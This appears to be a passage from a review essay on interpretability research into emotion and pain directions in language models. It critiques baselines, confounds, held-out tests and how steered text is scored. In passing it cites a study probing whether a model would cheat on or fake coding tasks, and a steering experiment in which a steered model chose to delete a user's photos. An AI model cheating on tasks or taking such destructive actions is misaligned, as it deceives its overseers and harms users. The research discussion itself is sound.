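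Both baselines are reasonable. Comparing pain sentences with neutral text captures everything that distinguishes them from ordinary sentences, including their unpleasantness, whereas pooled controls leave only the difference from the average of those particular controls. With the pooled baseline, a low cosine between the directions for pain and negative feeling doesn't show that the model represents them separately, because the subtraction would lower the cosine either way.

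A fairer test is how much of the pain direction remains after subtracting the best possible mixture of fear and negative emotion. With all directions built against neutral text, this depends only on the three cosines. If pain has cosines a and b with the two other directions, and those have cosine c with each other, the mixture accounts for this share of its squared length:

R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

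With a = 0.58, b = 0.77 and c = 0.66, the share is 60 percent, which leaves about 40 percent that neither fear nor negative emotion explains. The figure is approximate because it uses cosines averaged over models, but it supports a modest version of the team's claim. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that pain shares a substantial component with other aversive states and that the remainder is consistent across models. That remainder may still contain injury, as the "numb" sentences suggested, or any other property that the pain sentences share and the controls lack.

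Sadness is the most obvious candidate. Its cosine with the pain direction was 0.38, the highest of any negative state, which the researchers attribute to its closeness to psychological suffering. The design also contributes, because sadness wasn't among the five pooled controls and the team filled the negative-emotion category mainly with anger and disgust to avoid overlap with it. The subtraction therefore moved the pain direction away from fear, anger and disgust more directly than from sadness.

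Anthropic's recipe uses a different baseline, the average over all 171 emotions, which also affects what each direction means. The 171 raw directions sum to zero, so they can't all contain a component for "emotional text in general". But the average leans towards unpleasant emotions. When Hollowell sorted the 171 into ten families, 48 fell into clearly pleasant families and 111 into unpleasant ones. The direction for "calm" runs from that average towards calm, so some of it may just be the absence of unpleasantness. Adding words to the list or removing them would change the direction even if the stories about calm stayed the same.

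The average of all concepts seems to work well as a baseline for steering. Xenos and colleagues found that directions measured from this average steered better than ordinary differences of means in all three models they tested. But the baseline that works best for steering isn't necessarily the one that isolates an emotion.

### What neutral-component removal deletes

Most of these studies also apply neutral-component removal after the subtraction. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the main axes of variation among the comparison texts, each of length 1, the cleaned direction is

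ṽ = v − Σᵢ (uᵢ · v) uᵢ

This can delete emotion along with the confound, as the worked example with anger and length showed. How much it deletes depends on the comparison texts and on how the model's variance is distributed.

In the two models Khan and colleagues studied, a single axis held more than 99 percent of the variance among neutral texts, so any threshold between 30 and 70 percent would have removed that same axis. Removing it raised the average AUROC for emotion recognition, over all layers and eight emotions, from 0.62 to 0.88 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the larger one. The direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions had a cosine of 0.04 to 0.23 with the models' sentiment direction before the removal and 0.55 to 0.72 afterwards.

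Yet when Khan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all eight emotion scores, cleaning lowered its accuracy in all four tests, by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. The classifier may not have needed the cleaning. If all eight raw scores contain some of the same dominant axis, a classifier can cancel it by subtracting one score from another. A single projection can't do that, so an axis with huge variance can dominate the result. The drop in accuracy might mean that cleaning deleted useful information, as the researchers had feared, but it is too small to be strong evidence of that.

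Tagliabue and colleagues cleaned their pain direction by deleting axes taken from the control sentences instead of from neutral text alone. Those controls range from fear, anger and disgust to trains entering stations, so one of the main axes may well run from unpleasant to neutral. Deleting that axis would remove unpleasantness from the pain direction a second time, after the subtraction had already removed much of it. When the team switched to a neutral baseline, they also took the axes from neutral text. The rise in the cosine with fear therefore combines the effects of two changes, and the published figures don't separate them. Reporting the cosines before and after cleaning, for each baseline, would separate the two effects.

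Xenos and colleagues propose a more selective filter. For a target concept, they compute

A = S(target) − r × average S(other concepts)

where S records how far a concept's activations spread in each direction around the grand mean, and r sets the penalty for spread that other concepts share. They keep only the part of the steering direction that lies along the main axes of A. In the experiment with skewed topics, this reduced the direction's cosine with topic from 0.85 to 0.07 and restored the steering score to 0.54, without using any topic labels.

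Applying the same filter to emotions raises the question of what counts as a confound. If the comparison concepts are mostly unpleasant emotions, the filter will tend to remove their shared unpleasantness from anger as well. The method still beat the other steering methods on seven emotions in all three models, so any such removal didn't stop it from steering well. On AxBench, though, performance peaked with about 20 comparison concepts and declined with 50. Xenos and colleagues suggest that a larger pool adds noise or concepts that correlate with the target.

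### Valence and arousal

Unpleasantness is hard to remove as a confound because valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) is the strongest pattern in emotional language. A probe for fear can tell fearful texts from joyful and neutral ones just by detecting unpleasantness. If it also detects arousal (how intense or activated a state is), it can tell fear from sadness too. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so the probe must detect something else to tell them apart.

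*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a study by an independent researcher, compared directions for "calm" and "confident" in Gemma 2 2B. Their cosine was 0.11 when they were built from 100 hand-picked pairs of stories and 0.88 when they were built from 500 pairs written by a language model. The researcher concludes that differences of means collapse onto valence once the sample is large enough. But the source of the stories changed along with the sample size, so the language model may simply have written calm and confident characters alike. The results need replication, since the study covers only one small model. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the study under its rule against text written with language models.

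Researchers often support emotion directions by showing that they are arranged like human judgements of emotion, with valence along one axis and arousal along the other. The two main axes of Hollowell's directions accounted for 27 and 13 percent of the variance and correlated with human ratings of valence and arousal. But simpler representations of language have the same arrangement, so it isn't strong evidence for emotion representations.

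Hollowell found much of the structure already present in Gemma's input embeddings, which the model looks up before processing any context. Fixed word vectors contain it as well. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) fitted axes to human ratings of 13,915 words using GloVe, an older set of word vectors based on which words occur together. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) tested a language model's representations of 44,728 single words:

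| Representation | Correlation with valence ratings | Correlation with arousal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Hollowell's directions, two-thirds of the way up Gemma | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma's input embeddings | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| GloVe word vectors, axes fitted to ratings | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Single words in a language model | 0.71 | 0.23 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the word lists differ and only the GloVe study fitted its axes to the ratings. Still, word vectors, which represent only how words are used, can match Gemma on valence. Similarly, *Using Single-Trial Representational Similarity Analysis with EEG to track semantic similarity* (2021) used word2vec, another set of word vectors, to map emotional words by similarity alone, and one axis of the map correlated almost perfectly with valence.

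Arousal is somewhat better evidence, since it depends more on context. In Gemma, the correlation rose from 0.18 in the input embeddings to 0.67 in the later layers, so the model's processing adds something to what the embeddings contain. However, arousal lined up with the second axis only when Hollowell calculated the axes from all 171 emotions. It didn't when Hollowell used just the 45 emotions with human ratings, and Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

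An arousal axis can also be partly a topic axis. The high end of the GloVe axis has words for murder, assault and kidnapping, and the low end has words for shelves, drawers, cottages and meadows. A researcher who selected high-arousal and low-arousal texts might get a direction that runs from domestic life to violent crime.

To show that a direction represents more than valence and arousal, researchers need to compare texts that match on both. Tagliabue and colleagues included 200 intense positive experiences, and the pain directions separated pain from them in every model. Arousal alone can't explain this result, but valence could, because the positive experiences also differ from pain in valence. The fear and anger sentences match pain more closely because they are also unpleasant and high in arousal. Ideally, human readers would rate every text for valence and arousal, and researchers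 would compare only texts with similar ratings. Such comparisons could show that the directions represent something more, since the two main axes in Hollowell's figures account for only 40 percent of the variance among the 171 directions.

### Holding out a whole condition

Balancing works only for confounds that the researcher has thought of. A second safeguard is to test the probe on a condition absent from its training data, such as a new topic, writer or sentence pattern. If the probe relied on something specific to the training conditions, its score should fall.

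*Emotion steering moves cheat* shows how far it can fall. The study placed Gemma in coding tasks that it could either attempt honestly or fake, and used probes to predict which it would do. The probes predicted cheating, not emotion, but the statistical problem is the same. They read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The data covered 17 conditions, each a combination of a task and a steering setting. The AUROC depended on which runs the researcher held out:

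| Held-out runs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the runs | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| One of three batches of runs | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| One whole condition | 0.49 to 0.52 |

The probes had probably learned to recognise the condition. The model's rate of cheating ranged from 0 to 56 percent across the 17 conditions, so the condition alone is a fair predictor of cheating. Based on the published rates, and assuming each condition had the same number of runs, a probe that identified only the condition would have an AUROC of about 0.75, which accounts for most of the original score. The rest may come from other patterns that don't carry over to new conditions.

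A probe could pass this test. Under the same procedure, probes for how the model would describe its task, such as whether it would hedge, scored 0.65 to 0.80 at one layer. Those scores are uncertain, though, because the two AI judges that labelled the responses hardly agreed on most of these categories.

The equivalent test for AIPsy-Affect would be to train a probe on five topics and test it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. With the original three topics, each probe would have had only two to train on, so a failure might have meant only that the training data were too narrow. Keeman's transfer tests between texts with and without emotion words were also of this kind, since they changed the writer and style as well as the vocabulary.

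Tagliabue and colleagues could build the direction from four of their five categories of pain and test it on the fifth, leaving out each category in turn. If all five share a common representation, a direction built from physical, psychological, social and cognitive pain should also detect moral injury. Their cross-validation held out individual sentences, which doesn't test this when every category is still in the training data. They could also build the direction from the template sentences and test it on the natural ones.

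A held-out condition tests a probe only to the extent that it differs from the training conditions. If angry texts are longer than calm ones on every topic, a probe that detects length instead of anger will pass the test on each held-out topic.

### Do the pairs agree?

Before probing or steering a model, researchers can also check whether the differences within individual contrastive pairs point in the same direction. They can always compute an average difference, even when the pairs have nothing in common, so the average alone doesn't show whether the directions agree.

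The idea came from work on unreliable steering. According to Braun, Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a steering vector that works on average often has no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular inputs, and that some behaviours can't be steered at all. Braun looked for an explanation in the training data, using one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and 36 sets of two-choice questions about AI assistants' behaviour and personality.

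For each pair, let dᵢ be the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour minus the activation for the answer that doesn't. The steering vector v is the average of these differences, and the agreement among the pairs is

agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v)

Braun found that steering was easier and more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement, and for those whose positive and negative examples lay further apart along v. In a related paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering moved 29 to 43 percent of the test examples in the wrong direction, depending on the type of prompt. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, the share was about half.

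The agreement expected by chance is above zero, because each pair is compared with an average that includes it. If all the differences have length 1, the agreement equals the length of their average, which is about 1/√N for N unrelated differences. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.06 for the 250 training examples in the related paper, and about 0.2 for AIPsy-Affect, which has 24 matched pairs for each emotion. Comparing each pair with the average of the others removes this bias.

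High agreement between pairs can't rule out a confound, because a confound that appears in every pair raises agreement. If every angry text is longer than its calm partner, all the differences will share a length component, and the pairs will agree more than if length had varied at random. Good separation along the direction also doesn't guarantee that it will steer the model as intended. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that separate texts with a concept from texts without it, yet suppress the concept when added to the model's activations.

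Agreement is more informative when researchers compare it between groups of pairs. In AIPsy-Affect, they could measure how well the rage pairs about money agree with one another, with the rage pairs about medical failure, and with the grief pairs about money. If the direction represents rage, the two sets of rage pairs should agree. If the rage pairs about money agree better with the grief pairs about money than with the rage pairs about medical failure, the direction mostly represents the financial situation.

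## Does steering produce an emotion or a caricature of one?

Steering with a direction could mislead researchers even if the direction is free of all these confounds. If the steered model writes about despair, it may have entered something like a despairing state, or steering may only have made words for despair more likely, without otherwise changing how the model treats the situation. In the second case, the output would be a caricature, with the vocabulary of an emotion but not the judgements that normally go with it.

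### How steering can add emotional words and little else

As with the logit lens, adding αv to the final activation changes a token's score by α(u · v), where u is the token's output vector. For two tokens with output vectors u₁ and u₂, the odds of the first against the second become

new odds = old odds × exp(α (u₁ − u₂) · v)

The multiplier doesn't depend on whether the text is about a funeral or a train timetable.

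Suppose that emotional words make up 1 percent of what a model writes, and that steering at strength 1 multiplies their odds by 10:

| Strength | Odds multiplied by | Emotional words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 91% |

In this invented example, changing word probabilities alone turns ordinary text into emotional text, and then into almost nothing but emotional words. A real model might reach that point sooner, because its earlier output becomes part of its input, and each emotional word makes others more likely.

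Researchers usually add the direction lower in the network, where later layers can turn it into more than a preference for certain words. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) added it at the last layer, where it can affect the rest of the text only through the words it makes the model choose. This still raised Qwen2.5-7B's average emotion score across eight emotions from 69.5 to 84.2 out of 100. When a user in a counselling example was tired of doing the same things every day, the unsteered model replied that boredom is common and offered suggestions, while the steered model began by saying how exhausting this sounded.

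Fluent, fitting emotional text is therefore compatible with the purely verbal explanation, because a different opening can lead the model into a different kind of reply, which it then completes fluently. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* gives a similar account of why emotional steering changes behaviour, which it calls "lexical mediation". Refusals rely on words like "sorry" and "can't", while compliant answers often start with "sure" or "here", and the two groups differ in valence and arousal. Steering towards low arousal raised the refusal rate on one benchmark from 20 to 86 percent. The paper offers lexical mediation as one explanation, but it steered at every layer, so other processes may have contributed.

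Evidence against the verbal explanation would have to show a change in appraisal, the psychologists' term for judging what an event means, such as how dangerous it is or who is to blame. Ideally, the change would appear in answers without emotional words. Researchers could steer a model towards fear and ask for the probability that a friend who is an hour late has had an accident, or steer it towards anger and ask it to divide the blame for a crash between a careless driver and an icy road. If fear raised the probability and anger shifted blame to the driver, while estimates of rainfall or population stayed the same, a preference for emotional words would not explain the results.

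In a second test, researchers could isolate the verbal effect by adding each token's change in score, α(u · v), directly to the model's output scores, without changing its activations. If the resulting text were as emotional as text steered at a middle layer, there would be little reason to think that the middle-layer steering did more than promote words.

### The sequence in *The Pain Axis*

Tagliabue and colleagues steered 25 models with their pain direction on 50 neutral prompts about things like turning a page or putting an object in a drawer. Each model wrote 120 tokens at each of eight strengths. The team reports the same sequence in every model, though at different strengths:

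| Strength | Typical output |
|---|---|
| −2 and −1 | Calm or relaxed statements, mixed with concerned or alarmed ones |
| 0 | Calm, neutral or assorted emotions, but no distress |
| 0.5 | Early distress, such as feeling trapped, weighed down or unable to do a task |
| Middle strengths | Repeated statements of worthlessness and failure, mostly in the first person |
| 3 | Repetition or nonsense in most models |

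Some models broke down at a strength of 1, and others only at 2 or 3. Steering that only promoted words would produce a similar sequence, as in the invented example, so the sequence doesn't show whether the models' appraisals changed. The published sequence also covers only the two pain directions, one from natural sentences and one from templates. Steering with sadness at the same strengths would show how much of the sequence is specific to pain.

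Every prompt ended in "I feel:", which invites an emotional answer, and unsteered models also responded with various emotions. The team had built the direction from activations at that same colon, so steering pushes the model towards whatever it would have written there after a sentence about pain. Repeating the experiment with an open request, such as "Write a sentence on any subject", would show whether steering also produces distress when the prompt isn't about feelings.

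The researchers accept that adding any direction promotes its associated vocabulary, but argue that coherent distress with content absent from the source sentences would show more than that. Their best evidence comes from the direction built from template sentences, which promotes words like "burning" and "excruciating" under the logit lens. When they steered with it, that vocabulary disappeared. In 23 of the 25 models, the output resembled that from the natural-sentence direction, with statements about being unworthy, overwhelmed or lost. If steering had only promoted words directly, it should have produced the language of injury, so the later layers must have changed the direction's effect.

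But that change need not involve an emotional state. "Worthless" is a more natural continuation of "I feel:" than "excruciating". Both sets of source sentences also include grief, humiliation and repeated failure, so Salvaggio finds it unsurprising that a direction built from them leads to talk of worthlessness. At negative strengths, the output also stayed close to the direction's vocabulary, with "calm", "relaxed" and "concern".

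A few of the published examples hint at a changed appraisal. At strength 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B responded to a prompt giving a room's dimensions as four metres by five with text about feeling trapped and unable to breathe. At strength 1, Gemma 2 27B responded to a prompt about a finished computer update with text about feeling controlled and not understanding why it needed to update. In both cases, the distress concerns what the prompt describes. In contrast, at strength 1.5, Gemma 2 2B responded to a prompt about putting receipts in a drawer with unrelated text in which it repeatedly called itself a ghost.

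These are three selected examples from three models, and word association could explain the first, since small rooms are often associated with feeling trapped. Researchers could measure how often the distress refers to the event in the prompt, and whether it does so less often as steering strength increases. If so, weak steering may change how the model interprets events, while strong steering mostly makes it use more distress words.

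In other outputs, base models sometimes switched to the second person and insulted the reader, and some models, especially the larger instruct ones, added reassurance that such feelings are valid. These outputs don't sound like a single suffering speaker. Confessions, insults and reassurance all occur in writing about emotional pain, so the direction may evoke that kind of writing rather than any one speaker's state.

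First-person statements made under steering are weak evidence about the model itself. Salvaggio compares the experiment with one from 2024, in which Anthropic amplified a model's representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the bridge, but nobody concluded from those answers that it was a bridge.

In autumn 2026, critics demanded the removal of an "AI torture chamber", a GitHub user's project that steered models towards distress. Some reportedly sent its creator death threats. Ferreira (2026), in *'AI Torture Chamber' triggers massive backlash for putting chatbots in simulated pain*, attributed the reaction to people anthropomorphizing text predictors. Cameron Berg, who co-wrote the pain study, called the project "gratuitously cruel", while Lake (2026), in *Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models*, noted that the study does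 not show that AI can suffer.

### Fluent joy and garbled anger

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) trained probes to tell joy from anger in Reddit comments, then used the probes' directions at three layers to steer Llama 3 70B Instruct towards one emotion or the other. To avoid an emotional prompt, they asked the model only to write one sentence. They also steered indirectly, by adding one direction towards neutral and another from neutral to the target.

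Three people rated 20 sentences from each of the four conditions without knowing which was which. They scored coherence from 1 (unintelligible) to 10 (natural prose) and valence from 1 (strongly negative) to 10 (strongly positive). A program then checked the words against an English dictionary and a list of expletives:

| Steering | Coherence | Valence | Words in the dictionary | Expletives among these |
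|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, direct | 8.68 | 7.88 | 100% | 0% |
| Joy, through neutral | 8.22 | 6.70 | 99% | 0% |
| Anger, direct | 2.47 | 1.07 | 46% | 41% |
| Anger, through neutral | 2.40 | 1.08 | 53% | 43% |

Averaged over the two routes, coherence was 8.45 for joy and 2.43 for anger. But the raters agreed almost perfectly about valence, and none rated the valence of an anger-steered sentence above 3, so a study that measured only valence would have reported complete success. The raters also didn't say which emotion they saw, and a string of swear words could express disgust or contempt as easily as anger.

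Choi and Weber suggest that steering towards anger may push activations into regions the model has never encountered (discussed in the next section). Alternatively, the training that makes a chatbot polite may have weakened its representations of negative emotions, so that later layers can't turn the steered activation into coherent text. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't test either directly. The indirect route was meant to keep activations out of unfamiliar regions, but it didn't improve coherence.

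Another possible explanation for the swearing is the text used to train the probe. If angry Reddit comments contain more expletives than joyful ones, a probe trained on those comments could easily pick up profanity as a lexical cue. Steering would then promote swearing whether or not it also promoted anger. The generation settings included a strong penalty on words already used, which may have made matters worse, because a model confined to a few swear words would have to turn to less and less likely tokens.

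There was no unsteered condition, so we can't tell how much either intervention changed the model. A chatbot asked for one sentence may well write something pleasant without steering. If so, the joy sentences may have stayed coherent partly because they required a smaller change.

Text steered towards unpleasant emotions can stay coherent. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35, and collected more than 7,000 ratings of the text's emotional intensity and comprehensibility from 190 people. A strength of about 0.15 made the target emotion more intense while keeping the text comprehensible. The effect was largest for disgust and fear and very small for surprise.

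The collapse in Choi and Weber's experiment may therefore be due to their particular model, direction and strength. The "uncensored" model's success is consistent with their idea that politeness training weakens negative emotions, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

### Steering compared with prompting

A simpler way to get angry text from a chatbot is to ask for it. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with instructions for 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of famous people. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, prompted both that model and a GPT-4 model, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100:

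| Measure | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.3 | About 88 |
| Relevance to the question | 44.0 | 78.6 and 82.4 |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

(The last two rows show how strongly the answers expressed the intended trait or person, with the prompting scores from Llama.)

Steered answers expressed personality traits slightly more strongly than prompted ones, but they were much less coherent overall and often ignored the question. Bas and Novak warn that the automatic judge may favour caricatures over subtle, realistic text, so even steering's small advantage on personality is doubtful.

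The coherence and relevance figures are averages over all trials. If those trials include the strongest settings tested, careful tuning would reduce the loss. The study covers traits such as neuroticism rather than emotions, so we can't infer from it how well a prompt for anger would have done in Choi and Weber's experiment.

Yong and colleagues tested their method on 500 mental health questions. Steering raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for emotional richness from 66.1 to 78.8, with almost no change in completeness or professionalism. This matched the much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, but neither model was prompted to be warmer. A short instruction to Qwen might have achieved as much, so the comparison doesn't show that steering works better than prompting.

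### Scores that reward caricature

Much of the evidence for emotional steering comes from automatic scores, and some of these scores rise as the text gets worse. VADER, the word-list program described earlier, adds up the ratings of the emotional words in a text and converts the total x to a score between −1 and 1:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

A word rated −2 gives a text a score of −0.46 if it appears once, −0.84 if it appears three times, and −0.98 if it appears ten times, even if the text contains nothing else. Keeman's scenes of grief, which use no emotion words, have a slightly positive median score. A model's output that only repeats one negative word therefore scores as more distressed than a well-written scene of mourning.

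*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* scored steered text with VADER and with a model trained to predict valence and arousal. The two scores rose and fell together as valence steering increased. This confirms that the emotional tone changed, but neither score measures whether the text makes sense.

Word counts can also miss emotion. Tagliabue and colleagues rejected standard emotion classifiers because these don't label pain separately from general unpleasantness and may not detect distress in a non-human speaker. They counted "pain" and "hurt" instead, and found these words in 9.9 percent of the instruct models' outputs and 0.8 percent of the base models'. They say that distress without these words was much more common, but they don't quantify it. Their description of the sequence therefore depends largely on their own reading of the outputs.

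Emotion classifiers learn from labelled human texts, in which emotion words are reliable cues. They are therefore likely to score text high if it contains many such words and low if it conveys emotion more subtly, as the Reddit classifier's failure on Keeman's scenes suggests.

A language model judge has the same problem if it is told to reward vocabulary. Yong and colleagues built their directions from the answers of a model told to use emotion words and figurative language. They then told the judge to give its highest scores to vivid emotional language, imagery and figures of speech. Text can therefore score well just by having more of the features used to build the directions.

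The human check in that study doesn't solve the problem, because the human raters used the same rubric as the judge. Their ratings correlated with the judge's scores at 0.75 on average, from 0.57 for sadness to 0.89 for surprise, but this shows only that the judge applied the rubric much as people did. As the emotion score rose from 69.5 to 84.2, the similarity in meaning between steered and unsteered answers fell from 1 to 0.80. A change in tone makes some of that drop inevitable, but some may reflect a loss of relevant content.

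Presa and de Oliveira found that a single model judge often confuses near-synonyms, such as labelling horror as dread or embarrassment as awkwardness. They used five judges and required at least three to agree. This reduces the influence of any one judge's choice of words, but it can't correct a mistake that all the judges share. The judges had to choose one of twelve emotions and had no option to mark a text as nonsense. When the researchers steered with a random feature as a control, the text became incoherent, and the panel labelled six of the seven samples "confusion".

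When Presa and de Oliveira steered with one feature, the panel labelled all three samples as aesthetic appreciation at strength 8 and all three as confusion at strength 14. The stronger steering may simply have broken the text, as steering with the random feature did, which casts doubt on their inference that the two emotions are neighbours in the model's representation.

The wording of the question put to judges also affects the results. When judges were asked whether a text primarily expressed the target emotion, Llama passed for all 15 emotions in one test and Gemma for only three. When they were asked the looser question of whether the text could plausibly evoke the emotion, and Gemma was steered over a wider range of strengths, the two models performed almost equally well. Presa and de Oliveira explain that Llama tends to name the emotion, while Gemma conveys it through scenes and imagery.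 The stricter question therefore favoured Llama, whose output was closer to caricature.

### Better ways to score steered text

Raters should judge emotion and coherence in the same texts, without knowing which texts were steered. They should choose the emotion from a list that includes "none" and "makes no sense". Researchers should report the share of texts that pass a threshold on both measures, because separate averages can be misleading. If half of a model's outputs are angry gibberish and the other half are calm, clear prose, the averages will look as if every text were moderately angry and fairly clear, although no output is both angry and clear.

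Researchers should publish these results for the full range of steering strengths. Bas and Novak found that expression of a trait typically rises with strength and then falls, while coherence and relevance fall throughout. Reporting only the strength with the highest emotion score could hide a large loss of coherence. To avoid the selection bias discussed earlier for layers, researchers can choose the strength on one set of prompts and test it on another.

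Automatic coherence scores need to be checked against human ratings for each emotion and steering strength. Diallo and colleagues had the model that wrote the texts also rate how comprehensible they were. Its quality ratings correlated with human ones at 0.78 on average, but individual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.99, so in some cases the automatic score was almost useless.

A prompted baseline should use the same model and questions, with instructions tuned as carefully as the steering strength. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes such a comparison, in which people saw pairs of texts from steering, prompting and fine-tuning, each at its best setting. The raters were the study's own authors, so independent raters would make the results more convincing. Comparing the methods at equal coherence would also help. If steering then produces no more emotion than a prompt, the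 emotional text is no better evidence of an internal state than an actor's lines.

Finally, raters could read the texts with the emotion words and expletives blacked out. If they can still tell anger from fear by what the speaker notices, whom they blame and what they plan to do, the steering has changed more than the vocabulary. The same raters should also try this with unsteered answers, in case the questions themselves contain clues.

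## Does steering push a model into internal states it never reaches on its own?

When researchers add a vector partway through a model, the later layers process the result. Those layers learned from activations that text produces. If steering creates an activation unlike any of these, called an out-of-distribution activation, the layers still compute an output, but training never shaped that output. The model's behaviour may then show how it fails under unusual conditions instead of how it normally handles anger or pain. Choi and Weber offered this as one explanation for their garbled anger sentences.

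In a strict sense, nearly all steering pushes a model into states it never reaches on its own. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector or a difference of means almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces. Even a vector designed to reproduce another prompt's activation at one token fails to match it at the next. But adding a vector a millionth as long as the activation would also have this result, because the activations that prompts can produce are like isolated points in a continuous space. A more useful question is how far the steered activation lies from ordinary ones.

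### Measuring a dose in standard deviations

Suppose that a model's activations have a length of 100 and that ordinary texts vary along the anger direction with a standard deviation of 2. These numbers are invented. Steering at 5 percent of the activation's length then moves it by 5 units, or 2.5 standard deviations:

| Strength | Units moved | Standard deviations moved | Rest of the activation after rescaling |
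|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 5% | 5 | 2.5 | 99.9% |
| 60% | 60 | 30 | 86% |
| 180% | 180 | 90 | 49% |

If the scores follow a normal curve, about 1 ordinary text in 160 lies at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so a 5 percent dose takes an average text to an unusual but natural level of anger. No ordinary text would reach 30 standard deviations. If a text is already 2 standard deviations above average, the same 5 percent dose takes it to 4.5, a level that only about 1 ordinary text in 300,000 would reach.

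The last column shows that steering also shrinks the signal from the text. Layers rescale activations to a standard length before processing them, so adding a long vector makes everything else in the activation smaller. At 180 percent, the text's signal falls to about half its usual size, assuming the vector is at right angles to the activation.

A standard deviation of 2 is a plausible order of magnitude. If an activation of length 100 varied equally in all of Gemma 2 27B's 4,608 dimensions, the standard deviation along each would be at most about 1.5. But real activations vary much more along some axes than others, so a 60 percent dose could be within the natural range along an axis where texts differ a lot, while a 5 percent dose could be far outside it along one where they hardly differ.

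### The doses in two emotion studies

When Khan and colleagues steered their models, the effect grew in proportion to the steering strength. On film reviews, the cleaned direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions shifted the smaller model's preference for "positive" over "negative" by 0.160 at 1 percent, 0.400 at 2.5 percent and 0.799 at 5 percent, with no sign of a threshold at which the model starts to behave differently. The effect of the median random direction also grew in proportion, so proportional growth shows that these strengths were small for the model, but not that the resulting states were natural. The cleaned direction beat all 50 random directions at every strength, so the lowest strength would have been enough for that comparison.

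Even these doses may be large compared with the model's normal variation. In the smaller model, cleaning removed the one axis that held nearly all the variance among neutral texts. The other 895 dimensions share the remaining 0.3 percent, so the standard deviation along an average one can't exceed about 0.17 percent of the activation's typical length. A step of 1 percent of that length would then be about six standard deviations. The true figure may be much lower, because this variance comes from averages over whole texts, while steering acts on single tokens, which vary more. Emotional texts probably also vary more than neutral ones along an emotion direction. Khan and colleagues say their controls don't rule out shifts away from the normal distribution of activations.

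Tagliabue and colleagues used much larger doses, about 60 percent at strength 1 and therefore 180 percent at strength 3, where most models broke down. Choosing each model's steering layer to give the same ratio makes the doses equal in length but not in standard deviations, because models differ in how much their activations vary along the pain direction.

Another problem is that the team took the vector from an upper layer and added it at a lower one. Activations at the upper layer were about six times as long. More importantly, the vector describes how pain sentences differ from controls after the model has done most of its processing. At the lower layer, the same difference may lie along another direction. One of the team's ablation tests suggests that the direction does change between layers. When they removed each layer's own pain direction from its activations, the score along the direction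 they were monitoring fell by only about 40 percent.

A vector from an upper layer could still work when added at a lower one, because much of it may pass through the residual stream unchanged until it reaches the layers where it has its usual meaning. But the layers in between also respond to it, and it would not normally be present that early. To test whether this matters, researchers could build a second vector from the same sentences at the lower layer, measure its cosine similarity with the original, and steer with each. If the lower-layer vector has the same effect at a lower steering strength, the upper-layer vector was probably an inefficient version of it. If it has a different effect, the published behaviour may depend on the mismatch between layers.

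For the largest model, Qwen 2.5 72B, the team calibrated the steering strength at layer 60 but ran the experiment at layer 46. Activation norms usually increase from layer to layer, so the steering was probably stronger relative to the activations at layer 46 than at layer 60.

### A narrow working range

In the team's behavioural test, a steered model had to press one of two buttons. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, most choices at half the usual strength stayed close to those of the unsteered model. The usual strength produced many harmful choices. At 1.5 times that strength, the choices depended on the order of the buttons in a new way. These are the rates at which the model chose to delete the user's photos over pressing a button that did nothing:

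| Strength | Harmful button listed first | Harmful button listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | About 55% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 71% |

(The 55 percent figure follows from the overall rate of 75 percent if both orders were equally common.) The order made a difference of about 40 points at the usual strength and about 30 points in the opposite direction at 1.5. This reversal would not appear if stronger steering only made the model more inclined to cause harm. Every answer at the higher strength named a valid button, so a check for garbled output would have missed the reversal.

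Tagliabue and colleagues speculate that the threshold resembles a gate in biological pain processing, which lets through only signals that are strong enough. A threshold would also appear if the vector had no effect until it overwhelmed what the activation normally contains. These explanations differ on whether the model's activity along the direction could ever cross the threshold without steering.

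The team's best evidence on this comes from 140 conversations in which a user gaslights, insults or dismisses the model. These conversations activate the pain direction without steering, yet in 560 choices the model never chose a button that only caused harm. Natural activation may be too weak, since even gaslighting scored only 0.85 standard deviations above the average conversation. Alternatively, steering may cause harmful choices by a route that natural activation doesn't use. Either way, the steering result is weak evidence of what the model would do after an ordinary insult. The team recorded scores along the pain direction during the button trials to confirm that steering was on. Comparing those scores with the ones from the hostile conversations would show how far steering went beyond the natural range.

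### When a larger dose has a different meaning

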